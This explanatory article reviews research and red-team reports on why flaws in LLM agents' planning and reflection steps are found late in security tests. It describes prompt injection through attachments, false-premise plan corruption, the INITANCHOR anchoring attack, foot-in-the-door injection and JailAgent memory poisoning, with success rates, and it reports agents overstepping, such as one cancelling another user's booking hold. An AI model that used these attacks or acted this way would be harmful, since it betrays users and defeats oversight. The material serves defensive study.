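# Why vulnerabilities in the planning and reflection steps of LLM agents are hard to find early in a security engagement

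## What are the planning and reflection steps of an agent, and what does a security engagement test?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work towards a goal by taking actions such as searching files, calling other software, sending messages and spending money. More elaborate agents write a plan before they act and check their own work before they finish. Companies that deploy agents hire security testers to attack them under agreed rules and by a deadline. There are reasons to suspect that testers find weaknesses in the planning and self-checking late or not at all. This suspicion combines three claims that need separate evidence: that researchers rarely study these weaknesses, that testers rarely find them, and that testers find them late.

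### The agent loop

A single call to a language model takes in text, returns text and ends. An agent puts the same model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that stores memory, connects the model to tools and controls when the work continues or stops. The model that the scaffold calls to reason, plan and judge is the agent's backbone model. Each result returns to that model as new input, which can help the agent correct itself midway but can also mislead it.

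Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, a review of 274 papers, divide the agent loop into eight stages:

1. Perception: the agent turns the user's request and its standing instructions (the system prompt) into a working picture of the task.
2. Retrieval: it fetches relevant material from its memory or a document store.
3. Reasoning: it forms intermediate judgements from what it has perceived and retrieved.
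4. Planning: it breaks the goal into an ordered set of sub-tasks.
5. Action selection: it picks one specific action or tool call.
6. Execution: it carries the action out.
7. Observation: it reads the result back.
8. Reflection: it evaluates its own output or reasoning before it settles on a response.

Few agents follow the listed steps in order. Simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection, and agents use retrieval only if they have a store to draw on. Others repeat action selection, execution and observation many times within a single plan. The conclusion an agent reaches during reflection becomes an input to its reasoning in the next cycle.

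The "planning step" covers the first plan and any later revision of it. The "reflection step" covers every point at which the agent judges its output, plan or progress and uses that judgment in the next cycle. Both steps leave text in the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, reasoning, plans, actions and results from one run. Neither step acts on the outside world, so a bad plan does no damage until a later action carries it out. This delay makes the bad plan harder to find from outside.

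Take an agent that pays supplier invoices for a mid-sized company. One run has eleven steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Stage of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the request to pay a supplier's latest invoice | Perception |
| 2 | Opens and reads the invoice, an e-mail attachment | Execution, observation |
| 3 | Writes a plan: match the order, check the bank details, prepare the payment, pay | Planning |
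| 4 | Looks up the purchase order | Execution, observation |
| 5 | Looks up the supplier's record and finds a different bank account there | Execution, observation |
| 6 | Revises the plan to deal with the mismatch | Planning |
| 7 | Prepares the payment | Execution |
| 8 | Reviews its work | Reflection |
| 9 | Corrects whatever the review picked out | Reasoning, execution |
| 10 | Chooses the payment tool and fills in the amount and account | Action selection |
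| 11 | Pays | Execution |

Anyone who can e-mail the company an invoice can put text in front of this agent at step 2. The attachment is the entry point, the channel through which an attacker's content arrives. The loss appears at step 11. The failure step, where the attack takes effect, may be in between, at step 6 if the agent drops the check on the bank account, or at step 8 if the review passes a payment that it should have stopped. The attacker's content has to make it through each intervening step, and it will do so only some of the time. Shahriar and colleagues found no paper in which an attack makes the agent fail at the reflection stage, but they describe the same gap between entry and effect in attacks on memory: the content enters through a query, takes effect when the agent retrieves it, and influences an action some turns later.

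### Three ways to build the loop

Many agents derive from ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"; Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model writes free-text thoughts between its actions. Formally, ReAct expands the set of possible actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought is an action $\hat{a}_t$ drawn from $L$. It changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation; the agent appends it to the context, so $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. These thoughts contain the agent's plans and share the context with everything the agent has read. On long tasks the model determines when to write a thought, so a ReAct agent has no fixed planning step for a tester to target. Yao and colleagues reported success rates 34 and 10 percentage points above those of trained baselines on two interactive benchmarks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for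 Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts and actions. If that is right, a tester should be cautious about treating a written thought as the cause of the action that follows it.

A plan-then-execute agent writes the whole plan before acting on it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner that turns the user's goal into a structured list of sub-tasks and an executor that carries them out. The executor can be a smaller model, plain code, or a ReAct agent. Some systems add a verifier, human or automated, that checks the plan's logic and security before anything runs. Planning first helps security because a document the agent opens only after the plan is finished cannot add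 an action to it, though the document can still corrupt the data passed from one planned action to the next. The invoice agent gets little of this protection because it reads the attachment at step 2, before it plans at step 3, and it plans again at step 6 with even more outside material in its context.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added self-criticism that carries over to later attempts. An actor, often a ReAct agent, tries the task, and an evaluator scores the result. A self-reflection model then reads the record and the score and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent saves this account as a stored lesson and reads it before the next attempt. Memory usually holds one to three lessons. The evaluator can be another language model or something much simpler, such as a fixed rule. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, one version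 triggered reflection whenever the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or used more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

Shinn and colleagues introduced this self-criticism to improve task results, not security. They tested it on household tasks, question answering and programming. Among its disadvantages, they list that it relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success. An invoice agent that pays the wrong account promptly and in the right format may well pass such a review. Developers still use the design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that combines ReAct with Reflexion and keeps at most three lessons. Its reflection module writes each lesson as a verbal plan, so a fault in one step can pass directly into the other.

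### What a security engagement tests

A security engagement is an authorised test of a system with a fixed scope, access level, budget and end date. The most familiar form is the penetration test. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as a test in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways round a system's security features.

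Before testing begins, the testers and the customer agree on a scope and rules of engagement. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* defines the scope as what the testers will test and the rules of engagement as how they will test it. Scoping also divides up the testers' time. The standard gives the example of a customer who offers $100,000 for a test of 100 network addresses, or $1,000 for each. An agent is hard to divide this way. The invoice agent has one inbox and one payment tool, but there is no natural limit on the number of different runs it might produce.

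Testing an agent requires some extra preparation. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a law firm's description of its own tests, lists test accounts, data boundaries, prohibited actions and stop conditions among the things to identify beforehand. The firm then maps the agent's tools, permissions and apparent decision points. In some tests, it gives the agent an objective, withholds or blocks part of the route, and watches what the agent plans next. The article shows that a tester can test the plan itself, but it gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

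Access level settles what the testers can see. Shahriar and colleagues give the conventional definitions:

- With black-box access, an attacker can only send queries and observe outputs.
- Grey-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the system prompt or the description of the tools.
- White-box access includes the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) or gradients.

For conventional software, NIST rates white-box techniques as more efficient than black-box ones for finding defects in custom applications. It uses "gray box" slightly differently, for a test that mixes the two, so the label alone does not tell a customer what the testers will receive. More importantly, these definitions do not specify whether testers may read the trace, which contains the agent's plans and verdicts. A black-box tester of the invoice agent submits an invoice and sees only whether a payment is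 made. An attacker may also have abilities that do not depend on access to the model, such as writing to the agent's memory, controlling one of its tools or publishing a page that it will read.

NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Planning here means the testers' own preparation, before any testing begins. In discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare what they find with known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the possible vulnerabilities they identified, and after each success they return to discovery with more access. If an engagement includes testing from both outside and inside the organisation's defences, the testers usually start outside so that they don't use knowledge a real outsider would lack. The testers have a deadline, and NIST acknowledges that limited resources, especially time,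 often narrow the scope of testing, while attackers can take as long as they need.

The engagement ends in a report. Under the UK government guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (last updated in October 2024), the report should describe how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it, and include a summary that non-technical readers can follow. ZwillGen also preserves the prompts, plans, tool calls and logs needed to reproduce a finding.

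### Injection, and how to count a success

Del Rosario and colleagues call prompt injection the most significant vulnerability facing LLM agents. In direct prompt injection, a malicious user types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides them in content that the agent reads while working for another user, such as a web page, a PDF, an e-mail or a response from another program, and the agent treats them as part of its own task. A ReAct agent is especially exposed because its input for each new thought includes the latest observation. In the invoice run, the attachment at step 2 is the obvious place to hide such instructions.

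An agent may fall for an injection on one run and ignore it on the next, so testers have to use a rate to measure how easily an attack succeeds. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal, judged by a stated criterion. Shahriar and colleagues analysed 86 papers on threats, and 66 of them report this or an equivalent score as their main result. Only 19 of those 66 also report how well the agent did its ordinary work under the same attack.

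An attack's success rate depends on what the test counts as success, so that definition matters as much as the number. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents that the survey covers, simple injections diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but attackers reached their final goal in at most 17%. If an attachment changes the invoice agent's plan at step 6 but the payment fails at step 11, the attack succeeds only under the looser definition. A team that records only completed payments would count that run as harmless.

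### When an error is a vulnerability

NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. An agent's error meets this definition if an attacker can influence it and it crosses a boundary that the system's owner cares about. Many of the mistakes agents make don't meet both conditions, so they are outside a security tester's job.

Yao and colleagues describe a frequent fault in which a ReAct agent repeats its earlier thoughts and actions and cannot break out of the loop. They count it among reasoning errors, which made up 47% of the failed question-answering runs they examined. On its own, the loop is a defect that wastes time and money. It becomes a vulnerability if an outsider can trigger it at will and the owner needs the service to stay up. Resource-exhaustion flaws in general do occur in real agents. Shahriar and colleagues cite a testing tool, AgentDoS,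 that found 36 previously unknown ones across 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

The boundary can also fail without an attacker. ZwillGen describes an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The agent cancelled another member's hold on a place and moved its own user up the waiting list, though nobody had told it to. The agent behaved unsafely, but the booking system also seems to have an ordinary security vulnerability, since it let one member's software cancel another member's hold, and anyone might have done that on purpose. ZwillGen's reports separate conventional vulnerabilities, unsafe model behaviour, faults in the software that coordinates the agent, and product-design choices with security consequences, because each needs a different fix, though the firm admits that the categories overlap.

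If the invoice agent orders its sub-tasks badly at step 3 and pays a day late, it has a bug. It has a vulnerability if text in an attachment can make it drop the bank-account check at step 6, because a stranger can then redirect the company's money. The payment at step 11 may still look normal.

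## Is there evidence that failures in these steps are found late?

There is no direct evidence that testers find planning and reflection failures late. No published study appears to record both when in an engagement testers found each weakness and which part of the agent it affected. People who make the claim infer it from how these steps work and what practitioners report. There is stronger evidence that researchers rarely study these steps, because the survey of agent security by Shahriar and colleagues includes a count.

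### How often researchers attack each step

Shahriar and colleagues classified the 86 threat papers in their survey by the step in which the failure occurs. Eight did not describe a mechanism in enough detail to classify, which left 78.

| Stage where the attack takes effect | Papers | Share of the 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 54 | 69% |
| Action selection | 41 | 53% |
| Execution | 9 | 12% |
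| Planning | 7 | 9% |
| Perception | 6 | 8% |
| Observation | 5 | 6% |
| Retrieval | 5 | 6% |
| Reflection | 0 | 0% |

A paper counts once for each stage where its attacks take effect, so the counts add up to 127. Planning has far fewer papers than reasoning, but more than perception, observation or retrieval. Reflection is the only stage with no papers.

Sorting the same literature by entry point gives different results. Of the 74 papers that describe a channel, 56.8% attack through the conversation itself, meaning the user's query or the system prompt. Tool responses are a channel in 24 papers, observations of the agent's environment in 20 and retrieved documents in 17, with some overlap because a paper may use several channels. Again, none uses the output of reflection. The choice between the two ways of sorting affects how findings are counted. If an attachment makes the invoice agent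 drop its bank-account check at step 6, the entry point is an e-mail and the failure step is planning. A tester may well file this as indirect prompt injection by e-mail, and someone who later tallies the reports will not see a planning failure.

Shahriar and colleagues think researchers probably focus on conversational input because it is convenient to test without tools, lasting memory or several agents. Reflection is harder to test because the researcher needs an agent that reviews its own work and has to run it long enough for the review to matter. Among the 25 benchmark papers in the survey, 14 cover tool responses and 9 cover user queries, but none covers reflection output. A team that relies on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two benchmarks built for agent security, will not be testing reflection.

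The count of zero also depends on how the stages are divided. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack by Zhou and Wang (2025) that changes how certain or doubtful a retrieved text sounds. Depending on the tone, the agent either keeps rechecking its work, using up to 194% more tokens, or stops too soon, and accuracy falls by roughly 22%. The survey introduces this as an attack on the agent's ability to correct itself, but its stage analysis classifies it as an attack on reasoning. Another reader could reasonably have put it under reflection. Reasoning and planning are just as hard to separate in a ReAct agent, which writes its plans in the same free-text thoughts as the rest of its reasoning.

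Newer work has also begun to fill the gap, though it is still fair to call reflection rarely studied. Three papers appeared between May and September 2026. *OEP* (2026) described an attack that works through an agent's own reflection. In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) attacked the planner in a multi-agent system. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) described an attack on agents that revise their plans in response to feedback.

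### What a year of red teaming found

The best practitioner evidence comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on twelve months of engagements against deployed agents and adds seven kinds of failure to a list first published in April 2025.

One addition is session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces material early in a session that biases the agent's reasoning in later steps without triggering a safety control at any of them. In the invoice run, an attachment at step 2 might make a change of bank account seem routine. The agent then treats the mismatch at step 5 as explained, and the review at step 8 finds a consistent record. The red team found these attacks highly effective and difficult to detect. Neither the first input nor any later step looks clearly anomalous,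 so a defender has to analyse behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems had no means of doing.

This supports "seldom found" less strongly than it appears to, because "difficult to detect" describes the defences of the systems under attack, and the red team found the problem often enough to name it. The finding applies to testers indirectly, because a tester who inspects one step at a time misses what the defender misses. Microsoft also warns that testing the model apart from the complete agent, known as model-level evaluation, is not enough to reveal contamination. Testers have to run multi-step attacks across complete tasks. Those who spend the first days of an engagement prompting the model are therefore unlikely to find the failure in that time.

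That is a plausible mechanism for late discovery, but Microsoft does not say on which day of an engagement its testers found anything. It describes frequency in words and gives no counts by component. Contamination can bias any later reasoning, so it is not the same as a planning failure. Goal hijacking, another addition, is closer to one because instructions that look like part of the legitimate task silently redirect the agent's final goal. The team added these categories a year after its April 2025 list, but that does not show that testers found the failures late in any one test.

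Microsoft's findings on disclosure are more relevant to timing. Agents revealed their tool names, the structure of their system prompts and the interfaces to their memory, and many of the red team's highest-impact attacks depended on extracting such details. A black-box tester can hardly target a review step before learning that the agent has one and what it reads, so attacks on the planning and reflection steps will tend to come later. The delay may be short, though, because the testers often got the information by asking the agent.

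### Most recorded findings are familiar ones

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) provides the main counter-evidence. It describes two 2025 penetration tests of proprietary agent products, in which most of the weaknesses belonged to classes that security testers have known for decades.

The first product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. One or more agents locate the faulty code, others write the change, and a judge module picks among their answers. The developers had restricted the assistant to a list of terminal commands, but some of those commands could launch commands outside it, and the testers used them to run their own code on the hosting platform. Poor isolation then let them reach internal storage that held copies of users' repositories.

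The second product, a platform for building chatbots, let users run unrestricted Python code on the host, and one way of doing so bypassed the language model. The environment also kept data between sessions, so one user might have reached data left by another. None of these flaws requires the agent to plan badly or review its own work badly.

The GitHub assistant compared the error messages in a bug report with the actual code, and when the two disagreed, it often relied on the report. An attacker could therefore steer both the diagnosis and the proposed fix by filing a report with a false error. This is close to what happens if the invoice agent settles the mismatch at step 6 in the attacker's favour. Eykholt and colleagues present the finding as a way to compromise the repository through prompt injection, but classified by the step that failed, it belongs under reasoning or planning. They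 report no attack on the judge module, the assistant's closest equivalent to a reflection step.

Public reports about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that spread rapidly in early 2026, are similar. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about its security. They found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, concentrated in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution.

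Some of that familiarity comes from the method, because Akhond and colleagues classified the reports with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A corrupted plan would have to go under whichever software category fitted it best. They recognised this problem and separately analysed agent-specific mechanisms. They also treated the reports as concerns people raised, and did not confirm that each one was exploitable.

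### The nearest thing to dated findings

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, come closest to showing when vulnerabilities in each component were found. They classified 470 security advisories, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the system affected, and compared the full set with an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories from February.

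The most relevant category is the agent's context window, which covers everything the model processes during a session and so would include any plan the model had written. It accounted for 5 of the 190 early advisories (2.6%) and 11 of the 470 in the full set (2.3%). If weaknesses close to the model's reasoning were found later than others, this share should have risen. It didn't, but counts of 5 and 11 are too small to be strong evidence either way.

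Three other parts of the system had no advisories in February. By April, the host operating system had three, the connection to the model provider had two, and communication between agents had one. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the novelty of these surfaces, not to an absence of risk. But the operating system is a familiar target for security researchers, so a late first finding doesn't necessarily mean that the weakness was hidden in the model's reasoning.

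The study has no category for planning or reflection. Its dates also record public disclosure by a changing group of researchers, so they are weak evidence of how one team with a fixed deadline would have fared.

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary software faults, does have a planning category. It labelled 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in agents. When an agent looped endlessly, the fault lay in the planning component in 66.7% of cases, but such loops made up less than 1% of the recorded effects, so that percentage rests on a handful of cases. The study does not separate security flaws from other bugs, and it tracks bugs by year but does not measure how long they took to find.

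The paper's more useful lesson is about what people report. In the posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 60.6% of the bugs caused a crash and only 1.6% were silent failures, in which the agent did not do its task and left no record of that. Silent failures may be rare, or developers may seldom notice them, and a count of reports doesn't show which. The same uncertainty applies to the scarcity of planning and reflection failures in security findings, since a corrupted plan that ends in a normal-looking payment is easy to miss.

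### Do testers simply look there last?

Even if testers find planning and reflection failures late, the reason may be the order in which they work. They commonly start outside a system and move inwards, and they follow up the first weaknesses they find.

An account of agent testing on Mondaq, a site for articles by law firms and other professional firms, describes one such order. The testers first map what the agent can do and which limits apply, then try to get past those limits. Next, they check whether the agent will help defeat its own controls and whether its safety instructions can be changed. Last, they explore how far a compromised agent can reach, including into other users' agents. The sequence has no separate stage for the plan or the self-review.

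In one of these engagements, the agent ran system commands as a normal feature of its chat interface, so the testers had a foothold before they tried any attack. They then gained full administrative control of the agent's environment. After that, a tester has little reason to spend the remaining time checking whether the agent's self-review can be fooled.

The same testers did see planning at work when the agent, unable to reach the outside network by one route, tried several others. The account presents this as a danger of autonomy, alongside excessive permissions and weak guardrails, and does not treat the replanning as a weakness in its own right. Testers can evidently encounter a planning failure fairly early and report it as something else.

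The IBM tests can be read similarly. Eykholt and colleagues had the GitHub assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, which they say sped up the work but was not essential. They could have used this access to study the judge module closely, but they had chosen the repositories and the hosting platform as their targets, and most of what they found was there.

However, the order in which testers work probably does not fully explain why these failures are found late. Eykholt and colleagues also found that developers did not always log the agent's thoughts, actions and observations, so a tester who wanted to examine the plan at the start might have had no trace to read. Contamination that shows only across a full session also takes a long time to test, no matter when the tester starts.

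The hours testers spend finding each failure would separate these explanations better than the dates they find them. If testers find planning and reflection failures late only because they look there last, a team that starts with those steps should find them about as quickly as it finds anything else. If the failures are hard to expose, that team will still need more hours for each one. The comparison requires a log of the time spent on each step, including steps where the team found nothing, and none of IBM, Microsoft or the testers on Mondaq published one. Both explanations may be true, since testers with a deadline have a good reason to leave slow work until last.

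## How can an agent's plan be corrupted?

How planning failures arise partly determines whether they are hard to expose or testers merely leave them until last. An agent writes its plan from the user's goal and whatever text it has already read, so an outsider who supplies some of that text can influence the plan without touching the agent's code. Researchers have described four ways of doing this, which assume attackers with very different levels of access. Some attackers only need to get the agent to read a document, while others can edit its memory. Agents also make planning errors without an attacker, and an outsider can exploit some of these errors by triggering them deliberately.

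### A false premise that replaces a sub-goal

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes sub-goal substitution, in which an attacker plants a plausible intermediate result and the agent revises its understanding of the task to fit. A jailbreak, which tricks a model into output that its training forbids, tends to produce something visibly harmful that a content filter can catch, whereas a corrupted plan may consist entirely of actions that each look harmless.

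Suppose the attachment that the invoice agent reads at step 2 contains a false claim that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance team has already confirmed the new account. The agent's first plan, at step 3, still includes a check of the bank details. At step 5, the agent finds the old account in the supplier's record. The claim in the attachment seems to account for the mismatch, so at step 6 the agent replaces "check the bank details" with "bring the supplier's record up to date". It then updates the record, prepares the payment and pays.

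A finance clerk does all of these things in an ordinary week. A control that inspects each tool call separately would find a permitted tool, a known supplier and an amount that matches the order. The gap between plan and action may be even wider when other agents carry out the sub-tasks, as they can in the multi-agent systems that Wang attacked in *PlanFlip*.

In Chu's own example, a user asks an agent to summarise an e-mail thread, and a message in the thread leads the agent to also forward it to all the user's contacts. This is a weaker illustration because the planted text is an instruction, and a check on individual actions could well stop the agent from sending a private thread to every contact.

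Chu attributes much of the problem to how agents treat outside text. An agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the company that operates it, then to the user, and least to content from its environment. In practice, most agents treat that content as reliable. One remedy is to check the finished plan against formal safety rules before anything runs, which Chu rates as a strong guarantee but resource-intensive for plans in free natural language. A narrow rule would need fewer resources. For example, the invoice agent could refuse to pay any account that was not in the supplier's record when the run began, which would stop the substitution at step 6 from costing money.

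In theory, sub-goal substitution requires little access. Chu assumes the attacker is an outsider or an ordinary user who sees only the agent's inputs and outputs. But the survey gives no success rate for the attack, so the best evidence on how often it would work comes from experiments on similar attacks.

### Anchoring on the first plan

An agent that revises its plan after each result ought to recover from a false premise. The supplier's record at step 5 contradicts the attachment, so the agent could restore the bank check. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* measured how often agents recover and in which round of feedback.

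The researchers built 112 tasks in 16 domains. In each task, an agent assessed material from a third party, such as the description of a financial product, and had tools that could return evidence against the conclusion the attacker wanted. They tested four agent designs, all using GPT-5.1. These were ReAct, Reflexion, Self-Refine (in which the model criticises its own plan) and CRITIC (which checks the plan against independent sources of knowledge).

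They then ran three existing attacks and calculated a correction rate for each round:

$$\hat{\rho}_t = \frac{M_t}{N_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of distorted plans that enter round $t$, and $M_t$ is the number corrected in that round. The correction rate was 46.0% in the first round, 12.8% in the second and 7.1% in the third. Out of 100 distorted plans, feedback would correct 46 in the first round, about seven in the second and about three in the third. Roughly 44 would still shape the final decision.

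The drop might only mean that feedback fixes the easy cases first and leaves the stubborn ones for later. To test this, the researchers forced the distortion through the first round regardless of the feedback, then let the later rounds run normally. Attack success rose by 29.9 percentage points. The first round would otherwise have corrected about 46 plans in every 100, so roughly two-thirds of those plans survived to the end. They were the easy cases, so the order of correction cannot fully explain their survival. However, forcing a plan through also leaves a history in which the agent saw the feedback and kept its view, which could itself make later correction less likely.

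Attacks also succeeded more often when the material reached the agent earlier. When the same material arrived before planning, 43.5% of attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 38.7%, 34.4% and 29.9% when it arrived after one, two and three rounds, even though the agent had the same number of rounds left to correct it.

The researchers looked for causes by changing one condition at a time:

| What they varied | Condition | Attack success |
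|---|---|---|
| History the agent keeps | Every earlier round | 43.5% |
| | Only the preceding round | 30.7% |
| | Every round, with text that favoured the attacker made neutral | 27.2% |
| Direction of the first plan | Against the attacker's aim | 6.0% |
| | Neutral | 17.3% |
| | Mildly in favour | 45.1% |
| | Strongly in favour | 37.4% |
| Contrary evidence the agent sees | None | 58.8% |
| | Whatever it retrieves itself | 43.5% |
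| | Everything its tools could return | 18.3% |

An agent that keeps its earlier plans rereads them in every round, so distorted text in those plans supports the next distorted plan. This is only part of the cause, because 27.2% of attacks succeeded even after the researchers neutralised that text. The agents also failed to retrieve some of the contrary evidence their tools could return. Attacks succeeded more than twice as often when agents searched for the evidence themselves as when the researchers supplied all of it.

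A mild bias survived feedback better than a strong one, because a strongly biased plan drops criteria that the task calls for, and feedback can easily correct such an obvious error. By the same logic, an attachment that makes the invoice agent delete its bank check at step 3 may be less dangerous than one that leaves the check in place but gives the agent a reason to dismiss the result.

#### The INITANCHOR attack

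The researchers then built an attack, INITANCHOR, around these causes. A language model drafts trial documents, and the attacker scores them on how far they move the first plan, how much of the plan's normal structure they preserve and how well the shift withstands contrary evidence. The attacker uses these scores to refine a set of general rules on 15 practice tasks, then applies the rules to new documents without contacting the target.

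In the threat model, the attacker controls a document that the agent will read and publishes it before the task begins. The attacker cannot alter the model, the system prompt, the tools or their results. The study tests two levels of access to the target. At the higher level, the attacker can query the target up to 50 times in advance and read rough summaries of its plans. At the lower level, the attacker has no contact with the target and practises on a different model.

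The main test covered five backbone models and six agent designs (the original four, plus versions of Self-Refine and Reflexion with extra security instructions). INITANCHOR succeeded in 76.1% of attempts when the attacker could see plan summaries and in 72.0% when the attacker had no access. Without an attack, the agents reached the attacker's preferred conclusion 9.0% of the time. The first round of feedback corrected 46% of distorted plans under the older attacks, but 21% and 25% under INITANCHOR in the same two access settings.

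Access to the target therefore raised the success rate by only about four percentage points on average. Hiding an agent's plans from outsiders would do little to stop this attack. The attack succeeded 72% to 81% of the time when the practice model came from the same family as the target's model, and 65% to 75% of the time when it came from another family.

These rates measure decisions, not completed actions. An attempt succeeded if the agent's final decision followed the attacker's direction. For the invoice agent, that would mean deciding to approve the payment. Automated judges labelled the outcomes and agreed with a panel of human annotators in 89% to 96% of cases, depending on the agent design.

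The agents averaged 5.10 planning rounds when attacked at the higher level of access, compared with 3.89 without an attack, so they did not give in immediately. A long series of revisions in the trace doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has recovered.

Six existing defences helped only partly. INITANCHOR's documents contain plausible claims but no explicit instructions, so a filter that looks for commands has little to find. CaMeL, which restricts how untrusted content can affect an agent's plan and tool use, was the most effective, but it still let through 53% of attacks at the higher level of access and 49% at the lower.

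The researchers' own remedy worked better. After every round, a small model rewrites the agent's history as a record of completed steps, remaining steps, tool calls and evidence, leaving out the free-form reasoning and any provisional conclusion. For a Reflexion agent, this reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 35% at the higher level of access and from 73% to 28% at the lower. The researchers call these results preliminary.

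### Commitment in reasoning text

A ReAct agent's plan is contained in its thoughts. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an agent reconsiders an action after naming it in a thought. They placed a small, harmless request, such as a sum, before a malicious one in content the agent would read. They called this a foot-in-the-door attack, after the psychological finding that people who grant a small favour are more likely to grant a larger one.

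The main experiment used 510 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, each aimed at a single harmful action. Nakash and colleagues ran them on four models: Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini simulated the tools' replies, so the agents took no real actions. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the target tool with the intended parameters. The success rates exclude malformed outputs.

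| What the agent encountered | Average success across four models |
|---|---|
| Malicious request alone | 41.9% |
| Harmless request first, for a tool the agent lacked | 47.0% |
| Harmless request first, for a tool the agent had | 76.4% |
| The same, with a calculator as the tool | 81.8% |
| Calculator version, with the harmless request also written into the agent's first thought | 93.0% |
| Calculator version, with both requests written into the first thought | 97.1% |

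The second and third rows average the results for eight tools. GPT-4o-mini had the largest change, from 9.3% for the malicious request alone to 54.1% when the harmless request used a tool the agent had.

For the last two rows, Nakash and colleagues wrote text directly into the agent's reasoning. They conclude from these results that a ReAct agent judges safety mainly while composing a thought and seldom re-examines the action afterwards. Some agents expressed reluctance in a thought and then carried out the malicious request anyway.

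Once an agent has accepted one request from the planted text, it also seems to become more willing to accept the rest. Adding only the harmless request to the first thought raised success from 81.8% to 93.0%, most of the way to 97.1%, even though the thought didn't mention the malicious action.

An attacker who can only send a document could use the foot-in-the-door attack but could not write into the agent's thoughts. The 93.0% and 97.1% figures therefore help explain the mechanism but are not estimates of the risk from outsiders. A harmless request was far more effective when it involved a tool the agent had than one it lacked, so knowing the agent's tools helps an attacker a great deal. An attacker may be able to learn the tools' names by asking, as Microsoft's testers often did. All four models are more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

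#### A reflection prompt barely helped

Nakash and colleagues proposed making the agent reconsider the safety of each thought before it acts. They tested three versions against the calculator attack, which succeeded 81.8% of the time with no defence:

- Adding a request for self-reflection to the agent's own prompt left average success at 80.3%. For Mixtral, success rose slightly.
- Using a separate model to look for hesitation in the agent's thoughts reduced it to 69.8%.
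- Using a separate model to judge whether the agent could safely proceed reduced it to 6.5%.

The third version was much stronger but also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts. It checks the thoughts that follow an observation, and the invoice agent reads outside material three times, at steps 2, 4 and 5. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, about 41% of legitimate runs would trigger at least one. A company would have to pay someone to review the alarms, and people who see too many false ones tend to start approving flagged runs without much thought.

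### Steering the reasoning through memory

An attacker can also change what the agent retrieves without changing the user's request. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage method called JailAgent. It first masks phrases in the request and measures how the model's output changes, to find the words that affect it most. It then trains a small ranking model to prefer answers that reflect planted material. Finally, it changes how those words are represented so that a search of the agent's memory returns planted entries instead of genuine ones.

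Mao and colleagues tested three agents with seven backbone models and eight datasets. One agent answers general questions, another queries electronic health records and the third answers questions about long videos. The results for the first two with GPT-5 were:

| Agent and dataset | Planted material retrieved | Attack succeeded, by human review | Task score without attack | Task score under attack |
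|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, StrategyQA | 72.1% | 65.9% | 80.8% | 79.9% |
| General questions, MMLU | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| General questions, HotpotQA | 36.4% | 33.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% |
| Health records, MIMIC-III | 66.4% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Health records, eICU | 91.2% | 89.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% |
| Health records, TREQS | 68.1% | 61.6% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

Success rates were close to retrieval rates, which suggests that the main difficulty is getting the agent to retrieve the planted material. Once the agent retrieves it, its reasoning usually follows that material. Task scores hardly changed under attack, so a tester who checked only the final answers would have little reason to suspect an attack. Human reviewers had to read the execution logs to identify the successful attacks.

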